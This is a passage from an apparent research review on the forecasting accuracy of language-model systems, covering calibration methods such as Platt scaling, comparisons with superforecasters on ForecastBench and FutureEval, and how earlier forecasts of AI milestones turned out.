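On this reading, all five models were still overconfident, but by 4 to 16 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 was no worse than Qwen3-235B, which removes the main evidence for the claim that extended reasoning harms calibration.

Chance also inflates ECE. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability above 90% to only 20 events, of which 14 happened, and its other groups contained between 16 and 42 questions. With groups this small, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.06, about half of Claude's.

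Nel contrasts the models with superforecasters, whose ECE he puts at 0.03 to 0.05 without citing a source. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison with people in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. On 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.055 for the human crowd's.

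### Correcting a forecaster's probabilities

If a forecaster's errors are regular, someone else can correct them. The best-known method, Platt scaling, started out as a way to turn the raw scores of an older kind of machine-learning classifier into probabilities. It works on log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and replaces each forecast p with a new one, p′:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

If a = 0 and b = 1, the forecast doesn't change. If a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes about 89%, because multiplying the log odds by 1.5 raises the odds to the power 1.5, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. Similarly, 20% becomes about 11%, and 50% stays the same. A value of b above 1 corrects hedging by moving forecasts away from 50%, while a value below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving them closer to it. For example, b = 0.5 would turn 80% into 67%.

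The other parameter, a, moves every forecast in the same direction. Setting it to −0.69 halves the odds of every event, so 50% becomes 33%. A negative value helps a forecaster who predicts Yes too often. One bot maker in the Metaculus tournament whose bot had this problem withheld every forecast above 50%, and lost ground to bots that answered those questions. The maker could instead have used a negative value of a to lower the forecasts and still submitted them all.

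Researchers try values of a and b on resolved questions and keep the pair that gives the best score. The fitted values also test calibration, since for a calibrated forecaster they should differ from a = 0 and b = 1 only because of noise.

When Metaculus recalibrated the forecasts that bots made in its first two tournaments of 2025, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain is small in absolute terms, but it is about half to two-thirds of the Claude models' advantage over the base rate in the study by Li and colleagues, which used different questions.

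Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order when b is positive. In Dai and colleagues' test, a version of Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and left its AUC at 0.723. The human crowd was less well calibrated than the corrected model, with an ECE of 0.055, but it had an AUC of 0.958, and its Brier score of 0.061 was less than half of the model's 0.129. Part of that gap may be because the people could follow the news while the questions were open.

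### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 80% forecast, whether the question is about an election or a product launch. Dai and colleagues instead propose the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that takes the question and another model's forecast as input. It returns a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. The curve is a mixture of five Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves on that range. The curve's mean is the corrected forecast, and its spread measures the uncertainty in that forecast.

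The calibrator cannot learn the spread from outcomes alone. A narrow curve and a wide one, both centred on 60%, give the same probability of Yes, so a single outcome can't show which is better. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match how much people had disagreed about each question or, for Polymarket, how much the price had moved. They used 7,824 questions that had resolved before April 2025.

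For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator reduced the ECE to 0.027 and raised the AUC to 0.742, which a fixed formula could not have done. The spread also helped to predict the calibrator's errors, which were larger on questions where it was less sure. The models' self-reported confidence predicted their errors much less well. Self-reported confidence was more useful in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test on football matches, where the models' favoured result was correct in 49.8% of their least confident forecasts and 73.1% of their most confident ones. A model's confidence can therefore help to rank its forecasts even if it is not usable as a probability.

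The methods differed more on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform not used in training. Dai and colleagues' version of Platt scaling raised the ECE of the model Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered it to 0.059. That version multiplies the probability itself instead of its log odds, so this was not quite a test of the formula above. But isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a formula, also made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.141. The more likely cause is the change of questions, since a correction learned on one set can be wrong for another.

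A correction that helps one model can also make another's forecasts worse. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news and combines several runs of a language model. They corrected its forecasts using a = 0 and b = √3, about 1.73, which turns 80% into 92%. They took the value of b from theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to their benchmark. In one backtest, the correction improved the Brier score of an average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same correction to GPT-5.1 with search, and its score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A bot maker surveyed by Wilson and Bash of Metaculus had warned in early 2025 that calibration by hand could start to do harm as models improved.

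Recalibrating related forecasts separately can also make them contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues asked about sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Platt scaling increased violations of such rules by 28%. For example, if three candidates each have a one-in-three chance, scaling with b = √3 lowers each probability to about 23% and the total to 69%. Recalibrating a milestone forecast separately for each year would cause the same problem.

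### Are the models overconfident or too cautious?

Studies have found both overconfidence and underconfidence in models' forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models from 2023 were often overconfident, and Nel and Dai and colleagues found overconfidence in newer ones. Alur and colleagues instead found that models hedge towards 50%. In their example, OpenAI's o3 was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It reasoned that the record had stood for 14 years and had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

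Alur and colleagues and Nel both suspect the stage after initial training, when chatbots learn from people's ratings of their answers. Alur and colleagues think this stage teaches models to hedge, while Nel thinks it rewards them for sounding sure. Neither tested the idea, and it is unlikely to explain both results unless the studies also differed in some other way.

One such difference is that the forecasts that improved in Alur and colleagues' test were averages of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues, whose correction backfired, applied it to single runs. When some runs give 95% and others 70%, the average is in between, so averages tend to look cautious even if the individual forecasts do not. The superforecasters' figure in Alur and colleagues' study was also a combined one, a median across many people, and it benefited from nearly the same correction, with a best value for b of 1.72.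 Averaging could account for much of the disagreement, but not all of it, since o3 trimmed its forecast for Cielo's record within one run.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports caution in models given news articles and market prices. When the market price was close to certainty, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to give lower probabilities, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. The comparison covered only outcomes that happened, which weakens this evidence, because a lower probability for such an outcome always looks too cautious. A test of calibration has to group forecasts by their stated probability and also count the outcomes that didn't happen.

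In football forecasts, *LLM-SoccerArena* found no consistent bias in either direction, whatever information or prompt the models received. But it averaged the probabilities of seven model versions before checking for bias, so one model's overconfidence could have offset another's underconfidence.

Dai and colleagues come closest to separating the possible causes:

- **Model.** With the same prompt and questions, the ECE was 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.164 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.
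- **Way of asking.** Llama 3.3 70B had an ECE of 0.119 when it stated a probability. The figure was 0.265 when they asked it for a yes or no and used the probability it assigned to the word "Yes". The model reasoned before answering, and by the end it usually strongly favoured one word.
- **Questions.** Corrections that worked on Metaculus and Polymarket failed on Kalshi.

All three matter, so "language models are overconfident" is too general to be very useful. Recalibrating a forecasting system requires a record of its own forecasts, made with the same prompt on similar questions. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries, and a correction fitted to o3 or GPT-5.1 may not work for them.

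Bot makers have to guard against both errors at once. Some set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' forecasts, because a single confident mistake can lose more points than many correct answers gain. The maker of TomL2bot, which came eighth in Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, did this to limit the damage from occasional overconfidence. Another participant found that models tend to forecast in multiples of 5% or 10%, and mostly still do when asked to be more precise. This rounding matters much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Rounding 2% to 5% more than doubles the forecast, and the probability that AI reaches a distant milestone in any one year is often that small.

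### Calibrated dates

When a calibrated forecaster predicts dates, about half of the events should fall between the 25% and 75% points of their forecast distributions, and about 90% should fall between the 5% and 95% points. About 5% should come before the 90% interval and about 5% after it.

A more complete check uses F(T), the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by T, the date it actually happened. If the forecaster is well calibrated, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many events. Forecasters who expect AI progress to be slower than it is will get mostly low values, because they gave little probability to events happening so early. Forecasters whose intervals are too narrow will get too many values near 0 and 1.

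Forecasters can pass a calibration test by being vague, just as they can with yes-or-no questions. Someone who gives every milestone an interval of a century will rarely miss, but the forecast is too wide to use for planning. Narrower intervals are more useful, provided they contain the outcome as often as the forecaster says they will.

Platt scaling can also adjust forecasts of dates. Applying the formula to the cumulative curve F(t), rather than to each year separately, keeps the total probability at 100%. In the Metaculus crowd's February 2025 forecast for general AI, the 25% and 75% points were eleven and a half years apart. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, they would become the 16% and 84% points, so the same years would hold 68% of the probability instead of 50%, and the median would not move. A positive a would make every date earlier, which would correct for a forecaster who regularly predicts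 dates that are too late. Han and Budescu (2022) developed a one-parameter method for whole distributions in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* and illustrated it with data from a quarterly survey of professional economic forecasters.

Such a correction has to be estimated from past forecasts whose outcomes are known, and there are few of these for AI milestones. Suppose a forecaster has given 90% intervals for ten milestones, and eight of the dates fall inside. The chance of exactly eight hits is 19% if the intervals really catch 90% of outcomes, and 23% if they catch only 70%. The result is about as likely in either case, so it barely helps to distinguish between them. Having an 80% chance of detecting that "90%" intervals catch only 80% of outcomes would take about 85 independent milestones.

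Yes-or-no questions about AI have the same problem. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* simulated results for 64 of them, assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right. Luck alone gave the crowd a mediocre Brier score, worse than 0.207, in nearly a quarter of the simulations. A score on this few questions is therefore weak evidence of either good or poor calibration.

A review that counted only resolved milestones would find too many early arrivals, even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. If a forecaster's interval runs from 2027 to 2045, an early arrival can resolve the forecast within a year, but a late one can't for nearly two decades. It is safer to choose a date, such as the end of 2026, and score F(end of 2026), the forecast probability of arrival by then, for every milestone, whether or not AI has reached it.

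Finally, these calculations assume that milestones are independent, but AI milestones are closely linked. A single strong model can pass several benchmarks in the same month, while a shortage of chips could delay nearly all of them. If the hits and misses on n milestones have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information about the hit rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent milestones. With 20 milestones and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two. Metaculus gave some related questions in its bot tournament less weight for this reason. A forecaster who dated all 20 milestones too late may have the wrong view of AI progress, or may have had a reasonable view before one surprise brought all the milestones forward.

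## How machine forecasters compare with people on world events

Two live tests, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, compare machine forecasts of world events with those of highly skilled people. In 2025, people were well ahead in both. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had come so close that neither test showed a reliable difference.

### ForecastBench and the July 2026 result

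ForecastBench uses dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as share prices from Yahoo Finance, economic statistics from the databases FRED and DBnomics, and records of armed conflict from ACLED. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Many are about one-off events, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

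ForecastBench's scoring starts from the Brier score. Participants answer different questions in different months, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty. Since March 2026 it has also converted the results to a "Brier Index". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that a forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gets 100%. The formula 100 × (1 − √Brier) fits both points, and would turn a Brier score of 0.09 into 70%.

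The conversion does not change anyone's rank, but indexes from different months can't safely be compared. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, yet their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale had changed, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market scores.

In March 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model assess the reasoning before it produces a probability.

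The institute calculated a p-value for each system, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a gap real. But a high p-value doesn't prove equal accuracy, because a small sample can also produce one. The superforecasters' median still had the best overall score, and values around 0.15 fit a modest human lead slightly better than an exact tie.

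Results differ by type of question. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May. In July, a preliminary leaderboard ranked 17 submissions above them. It lists a system once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. Language models have an obvious advantage on these questions, which mostly depend on looking up data and working out base rates. The institute therefore gives more weight to the market questions, where Cassi and one anonymous entrant ranked above the superforecasters for the first time. Participants could see the market price on those questions, so the rankings don't purely reflect judgement, and *The copier line* found that no entrant had demonstrably beaten that price.

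Parity came a little earlier than expected. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Using a straight-line trend, the institute projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* announced the October figures. One reader thought the comparison was unfair to the models because it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection applies less to the July result because Cassi's system is an ensemble.

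### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, thought the comparison unfair to the people. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The company cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the term "superforecaster", in which teams consistently beat individuals.

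The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself lists the 2024 date as a caveat and acknowledges that the statistical extrapolation connecting old human forecasts to new machine ones gets less reliable with time. People may also have improved since then. In an experiment with 991 participants, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate, and today's assistants are far better. Matching the superforecasters of 2024 is therefore probably easier than matching those of 2026.

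Good Judgment also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions, because anyone can settle them from a table. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and problems with little data. This is a fair complaint about the benchmark's coverage, but it doesn't show that people would do better on the clients' questions. The company adds that it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its own client work, but admits that the sample is small.

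The *Financial Times* backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so a few well-judged meetings could account for the whole difference.

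Superforecasters' recent record against markets looks good. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two sets of forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election, but includes no AI system. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better) if the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska, or 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican won. Races in one election tend to swing together, and the superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. The result may therefore reflect one good judgement about the national mood.

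A new human baseline would settle much of this. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from them by early December.

### FutureEval's bots and Pros

FutureEval recruits people for each season, which keeps its human baseline current. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method for the season that ran from January to April 2026. Bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots had to answer in the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides could use much the same news.

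Metaculus compares a team of Pros with a team of bots. It picks the ten bots that rank highest on questions the Pros don't answer. Ranking them on the shared questions would tend to favor bots that had been lucky on those questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the Pros give an event 80% and the bots give it 70%, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13, if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or +41, if it doesn't.

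The table shows the average score for every season in which Metaculus made the comparison. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. The p-value for spring 2026 is double the one-sided 0.247 that Metaculus published, to match the two-sided figure for the summer. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
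|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6 | 0.935 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave what happened a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. At −0.26, the bots' probability is lower by about a quarter of 1%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, concludes that the data can't confirm a real Pro lead. The data can't rule one out either, since the interval allows for a lead of six points. The improvement from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The big change came between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, a gap in which the series has no human comparison.

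The intervals suggest that bots and Pros came to give similar answers, as well as drawing level on average. The interval narrowed from about 17 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 7 in spring 2026, although both seasons had just under 100 shared questions. With a similar number of questions, an interval narrows like that when the two teams differ less on each one.

Both the models and the software around them contributed. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best simple bot came 18th out of 173, behind bots that did more elaborate research. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. More reasoning also helped. Metaculus ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no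 difference, this would happen by luck only once in 256 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the eight pairs answered the same questions, but this is still better evidence than KalshiBench's for the opposite view.

People did better against bots in the individual rankings than in the team scores. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. One likely reason for the difference between individual and team results is that the Pros could read one another's forecasts. Each Pro's forecast already contained some of the group's knowledge, so combining the Pros' forecasts improved the score less than combining those of bots that had worked separately.

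In spring the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus scored the bots at −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical questions. The multiple-choice score means little because there were only nine such questions. The numerical score is more interesting because bots had scored −23.2 on such questions less than a year earlier, and a forecast of a date is also a distribution over numbers.

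FutureEval answers part of Good Judgment's objection, because its human forecasters are current and can talk to each other, yet still don't clearly beat the bots. But Metaculus scores only the forecast standing when a question closes, after three days, so the Pros have little chance to show how well they update over weeks.

### Open tournaments and trading profits

Bots and people also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he cites the standings as one reason he now thinks they are close,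 but he calls the Cup results more like exhibitions than stringent tests.

Founders of forecasting companies point to their trading profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one founder told the blogger Scott Alexander his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader can choose which contracts to bet on, and a bot can check hundreds a week, so such profits show that a bot can quickly find some badly priced contracts. Beating the best people on a fixed list of questions is a different skill. Alexander judged in July that bots and people were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

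People disagree about whether the bots will outperform the Pros. If the scores of Metaculus's simple bots kept rising in a straight line, the bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that most of the remaining error is chance and that skilled people are already near the limit. Their prediction would gain support if the scores levelled off at parity, but so far the scores have only reached parity, which fits both views.

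### Why earlier claims of parity met with doubt

Claims that machines had caught up with top forecasters began well before 2026, but most relied on backtests. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews the evidence up to May, found none of them conclusive. Phan and colleagues' system scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Before recalibration it had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts were not recalibrated. The result also did not replicate on a different set of questions.

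The most careful claim came from Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater, whose AIA Forecaster works in three steps. First, several agents, each a language model that decides what to search for next, research the question separately and give a probability. A supervisor model then reads their reasoning and runs further searches to settle their disagreements. The last step is the recalibration with b = √3 described earlier. The supervisor's searches matter because a model that only read the agents' forecasts and picked a final number gave too much weight to outlying forecasts and did worse than a plain average.

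On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. The developers looked for leaked information and found it in 1.65% of search results, but a system may read dozens of results for one question. If it read 40, and leaks fell at random, about half of the questions would have had at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share. But the system's lead was only 0.003. In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, leaky pages improved a model's score by 0.134 on the affected questions, and a gain of that size on just over 2% of the questions would account for the whole lead.

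Alur and colleagues knew about this problem and also ran a live test on 64 prediction markets between 15 and 26 August 2025. The system scored 0.1002, close to the market's score, and they acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to show which was more accurate. The test did not include superforecasters. In another backtest, on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system did slightly worse than the market. So in 2025 there was decent evidence that the best machine forecasts were close to market prices in accuracy, but no evidence from a live test that they equalled a panel of top forecasters.

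Backtests are improving. In Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, a benchmark built by FutureSearch, agents research 1,907 resolved questions using a copy of the internet saved before the outcomes were known. This prevents them from looking up the answers, but a model may still have learned the outcomes from its training data.

### What models know without research

The study of Polymarket questions by Li and colleagues, from September 2026, gave the models no search results, and even the Claude models barely beat the base rate. This shows how much of a bot's skill comes from research. In AIA Forecaster's live test, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse, at about 0.36, much worse than answering 50% every time. The study by Li and colleagues includes no human forecasts or market prices, so it doesn't measure how far the models were behind people.

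Newer models did no better here either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, and the two Sonnet versions did not differ significantly. By contrast, models have improved rapidly in FutureEval, where they read the news before answering. Newer models may mainly be better at finding and using information, which a test without any information can't measure.

Scores varied more between subjects than between Claude models. The table covers events after June 2025 and leaves out two subjects with only 14 questions each.

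| Subject | Questions | Brier scores of the four Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123–0.166 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102–0.229 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159–0.190 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164–0.176 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.165–0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195–0.208 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198–0.202 |

Models may have scored better on weather than on sport only because the weather questions had a more lopsided split of answers. Li and colleagues don't give base rates by subject, so the scores don't show that models understand weather better. The wide range of scores for geopolitics is mostly due to the small number of questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 questions, a gap that four or five confident mistakes would produce. Li and colleagues don't have a separate category for AI.

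Li and colleagues also compared events from before 2025, which the Claude models could have read about in training, with events after June 2025. If the models had remembered outcomes, they should have done much better on the older events. All four did slightly worse on them, with scores of 0.196 to 0.220 compared with 0.183 to 0.192, but the two sets contain different questions and the older ones may have been harder. On older questions, the models did at least as well on the most heavily traded markets as on obscure ones, while on newer questions they did worse on the heavily traded ones. This difference indicates some memory, because heavily traded markets cover famous events, which are easier to recall but apparently harder to predict.

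### From next month to the next decade

The questions in these tests resolve within days or months and have written resolution criteria, and most concern matters that the news covers closely. ForecastBench lists a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, a FutureEval season lasts about four months, and AIA Forecaster's live test lasted less than two weeks. A question about an AI milestone in the 2030s may take years to resolve, and it may lack written criteria and close news coverage.

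There is still a case for trusting machine forecasters with long-term questions. Superforecasters also earn their reputation on short-term questions, and institutions consult them about long-term ones. Anyone who accepts that practice for people has some reason to accept it for a machine with an equal record. Some of the skills should carry over, such as finding a sensible base rate or noticing that an outcome requires several things to go right.

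Alexander compared machine and human forecasts on whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10% depending on how she read the wording. FutureSearch's answer took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The agreement suggests that the systems reason about distant events much as a superforecaster does, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

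There is some evidence on how well crowds of people forecast over longer horizons. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers examined about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. They found that events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but they also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. An average over so many forecasts can hide poor results on the longest questions, particularly if most of the forecasts had short horizons.

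Machine forecasters' main advantage is speed. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. For another, it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This kind of research improves scores when an obscure document already contains evidence of the outcome. It may not help as much with a milestone ten years away, because no early results exist to be found.

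Forecasting habits that work over a few months can also mislead over many years. Metaculus prompts its simple bots with a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for a tournament in which 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved No. But an event with a 3% chance of happening in any quarter has a 70% chance of happening within ten years. If a forecaster thinks the quarterly chance is 2%, their expected Brier score on a three-month question is worse by only (0.03 − 0.02)², or 0.0001, so a tournament of short questions could run for years without exposing the error. Over ten years, the same belief implies a 55% chance instead of 70% and worsens the expected score by 0.0225, which is more than GPT-4.5's whole deficit to the superforecasters in October 2025.

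Models' forecasting skill has already failed to transfer to one related task, answering conditional questions such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Models have improved since then, but the experts Alexander spoke to still thought them worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Forecasts of AI milestones often include conditions, such as the LEAP panel's "if it happens before 2100" or the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.

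Comparisons with human forecasters are also less useful for long-range questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for such questions. Alexander notes that AI experts have in the past predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did. If so, a machine could match the superforecasters and still forecast AI poorly. When he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, verified by cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He had hoped for higher probabilities and concluded that such systems are probably not good at this kind of question, though he admitted that this conclusion was convenient because he disliked the forecasts.

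Questions that resolve soon also help developers improve their systems. A bot maker who enters Metaculus's fortnightly contest learns within weeks whether a change helped, and can drop it if it didn't, but a developer trying to improve forecasts for 2040 gets no such feedback. Parity between machines and people on ForecastBench and FutureEval is therefore good evidence about AI questions similar to the ones in those tests, such as whether a company will release a model by March. For the date of AGI, it is a reason to take a machine forecast about as seriously as a superforecaster's, though neither has much of a record on forecasts that far ahead.

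## How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Many of the forecasts people have made about AI milestones can now be checked, and most of those made since 2022 predicted slower progress than occurred. Language models have almost no comparable record. Researchers have tested them on related tasks, such as predicting benchmark scores or the results of experiments, but nobody seems to have published a scored set of their forecasts of when AI would reach particular milestones.

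### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave four AI results that later happened.

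| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% had a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% had a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

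The superforecasters were somewhat unlucky with that result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If two problems had been that hard, AI would probably have missed gold in 2025, and 2.3% would have looked like a sensible forecast for at least another year. But the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the other three results, which don't depend on one year's choice of problems.

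The participants were cautious about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both questions, as they were about AI. Optimism about their own fields made the experts more accurate on the AI questions and less accurate on the climate ones, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

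Individual participants from both groups also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The rule was hard to beat because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100, so the institute has not yet learned from the tournament whose long-run forecasts to trust, as it had hoped to.

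### AI researchers' dates

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded the answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found that the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Their median date for a passable high-school history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right.

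In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked a mostly new group the same questions, and their forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all earlier than the median forecast. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, the researchers expected an AI to beat poker champions in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

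By 2023, nine of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey had arrived earlier than the researchers' median forecasts, and none had arrived late. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too conservative, because the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. The researchers' 90% intervals are better evidence. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before their intervals began, which means that the researchers gave each less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If those probabilities had been accurate, we would expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early.

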